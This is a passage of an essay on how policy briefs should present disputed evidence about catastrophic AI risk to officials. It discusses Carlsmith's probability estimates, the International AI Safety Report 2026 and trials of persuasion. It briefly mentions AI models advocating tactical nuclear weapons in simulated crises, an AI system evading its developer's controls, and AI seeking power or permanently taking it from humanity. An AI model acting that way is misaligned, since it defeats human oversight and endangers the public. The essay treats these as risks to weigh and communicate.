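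Test results are more concrete, but officials can easily read too much into them. In one analysis Lohn cites, AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That figure would make a striking first line for a brief, but officials might well take it as a forecast, given the halo effect that Spohn and colleagues found for large numbers. Lohn notes that experts still don't know how a real crisis would develop or how far leaders would defer to an AI system's advice.

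The trials that tested stories, including Schiff and Schiff's emails about AI, are a poor guide to how officials would respond to a single incident, because an official might treat a recent accident or test failure more like evidence than an anecdote.

By Carlsmith's figures, one incident can prove little about the whole argument. Suppose a serious failure convinced a reader that AI systems would certainly cause a trillion dollars of damage if the first three premises held. The probability of the fourth premise would rise from 65% to 100%, but the overall probability of catastrophe would rise only from 5.1% to 7.9%. The incident might even lower the overall probability, because Carlsmith expects early failures to prompt governments and companies to correct some problems before they become catastrophic.

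An incident is better evidence for a proportionate request. If an AI system has evaded its developer's controls, that is a direct reason to require companies to report such failures or submit to outside testing. Such a request rests on an observed event, depends less on the dispute about extinction, and is less burdensome. A brief that uses the same incident to justify a worldwide ban still needs the rest of the argument about catastrophic risk.

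### How the International AI Safety Report words disputed evidence

The most prominent attempt to summarise this evidence for governments is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. More than 100 experts wrote it under Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel that included nominees from over 30 countries. It is far longer than a policy brief, but it also has to inform non-specialists about risks on which experts disagree.

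They mainly separate what researchers have documented from what remains uncertain, without combining everything into one probability. AI Governance Tracker's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AI-enabled fraud and crime as an established risk and loss of control as an uncertain one. The experts judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, they also left open how far AI increases the danger from weapons in practice.

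The experts also describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may choose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, while those that wait for firm evidence may act too late. The experts do not say which mistake is worse, and they make no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*.

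This format avoids the main faults of a headline probability, since a reader can see which claims are well supported. It also lets governments that disagree about regulation use the same document. But an official who has only ten minutes may read "uncertain" as "unlikely", or as permission to wait. The 2012 brief also described its evidence carefully, but many readers still missed its caution.

Its judgements about AI capabilities also go out of date quickly. The report was published in February 2026, and by the end of the year companies had largely replaced the models it called "current systems". A brief that repeats old judgements about AI could therefore mislead officials, much as an outdated briefing apparently misled some of Zelizer's legislators. A writer who borrows from the report should give its date and check whether newer tests show different results.

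### Persuading and informing

Whether a brief should persuade or only inform matters more for AI catastrophe than for tax reminders, because which facts it leaves out can determine what the reader concludes.

Campaigners have a reasonable case for simplifying. Officials ignore most unsolicited briefs, so a balanced account may go unread. Officials also hear from companies that want fewer rules, and those companies have no duty to present both sides. If the danger is real, a brief that officials ignore because it has too many qualifications could do more harm than one that somewhat overstates the risk.

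The case against is that officials can find out what a brief omitted. A minister who repeats "experts say AI could kill everyone" in public, and then hears from her own science adviser that many experts disagree, may stop trusting the sender and may trust the next warning less, even if it comes from someone more careful. Lohn quotes the risk analyst Terje Aven, who thinks some common ways of presenting risk are "simply misguiding the decision-maker". Bad arguments can also persuade people, as the two American experiments on rent control suggest.

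The trials can't settle this, because they rarely follow readers long enough for them to hear the other side. Researchers could test it by giving one group of officials a one-sided brief on AI risk and another group one that makes the same recommendation but mentions the dispute. A week later, both groups would read a sceptical expert's rebuttal, then say whether they still supported the recommendation and whether they would read another brief from the same sender. If the one-sided brief did better at first but worse after the rebuttal, campaigners would know how much they had lost by simplifying.

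Until then, it seems best to be open about both the recommendation and the disagreement. A writer could do this in three sentences: "Experts disagree widely about whether AI could permanently take power from humanity. But one researcher who fears this, and a group of forecasters who mostly don't, both estimate about a one in ten chance that AI systems will seek power and cause a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. We recommend that companies test for this behaviour before releasing a model." An official can disagree with that recommendation, but she is unlikely to find out later that she wasn't told about the dispute.
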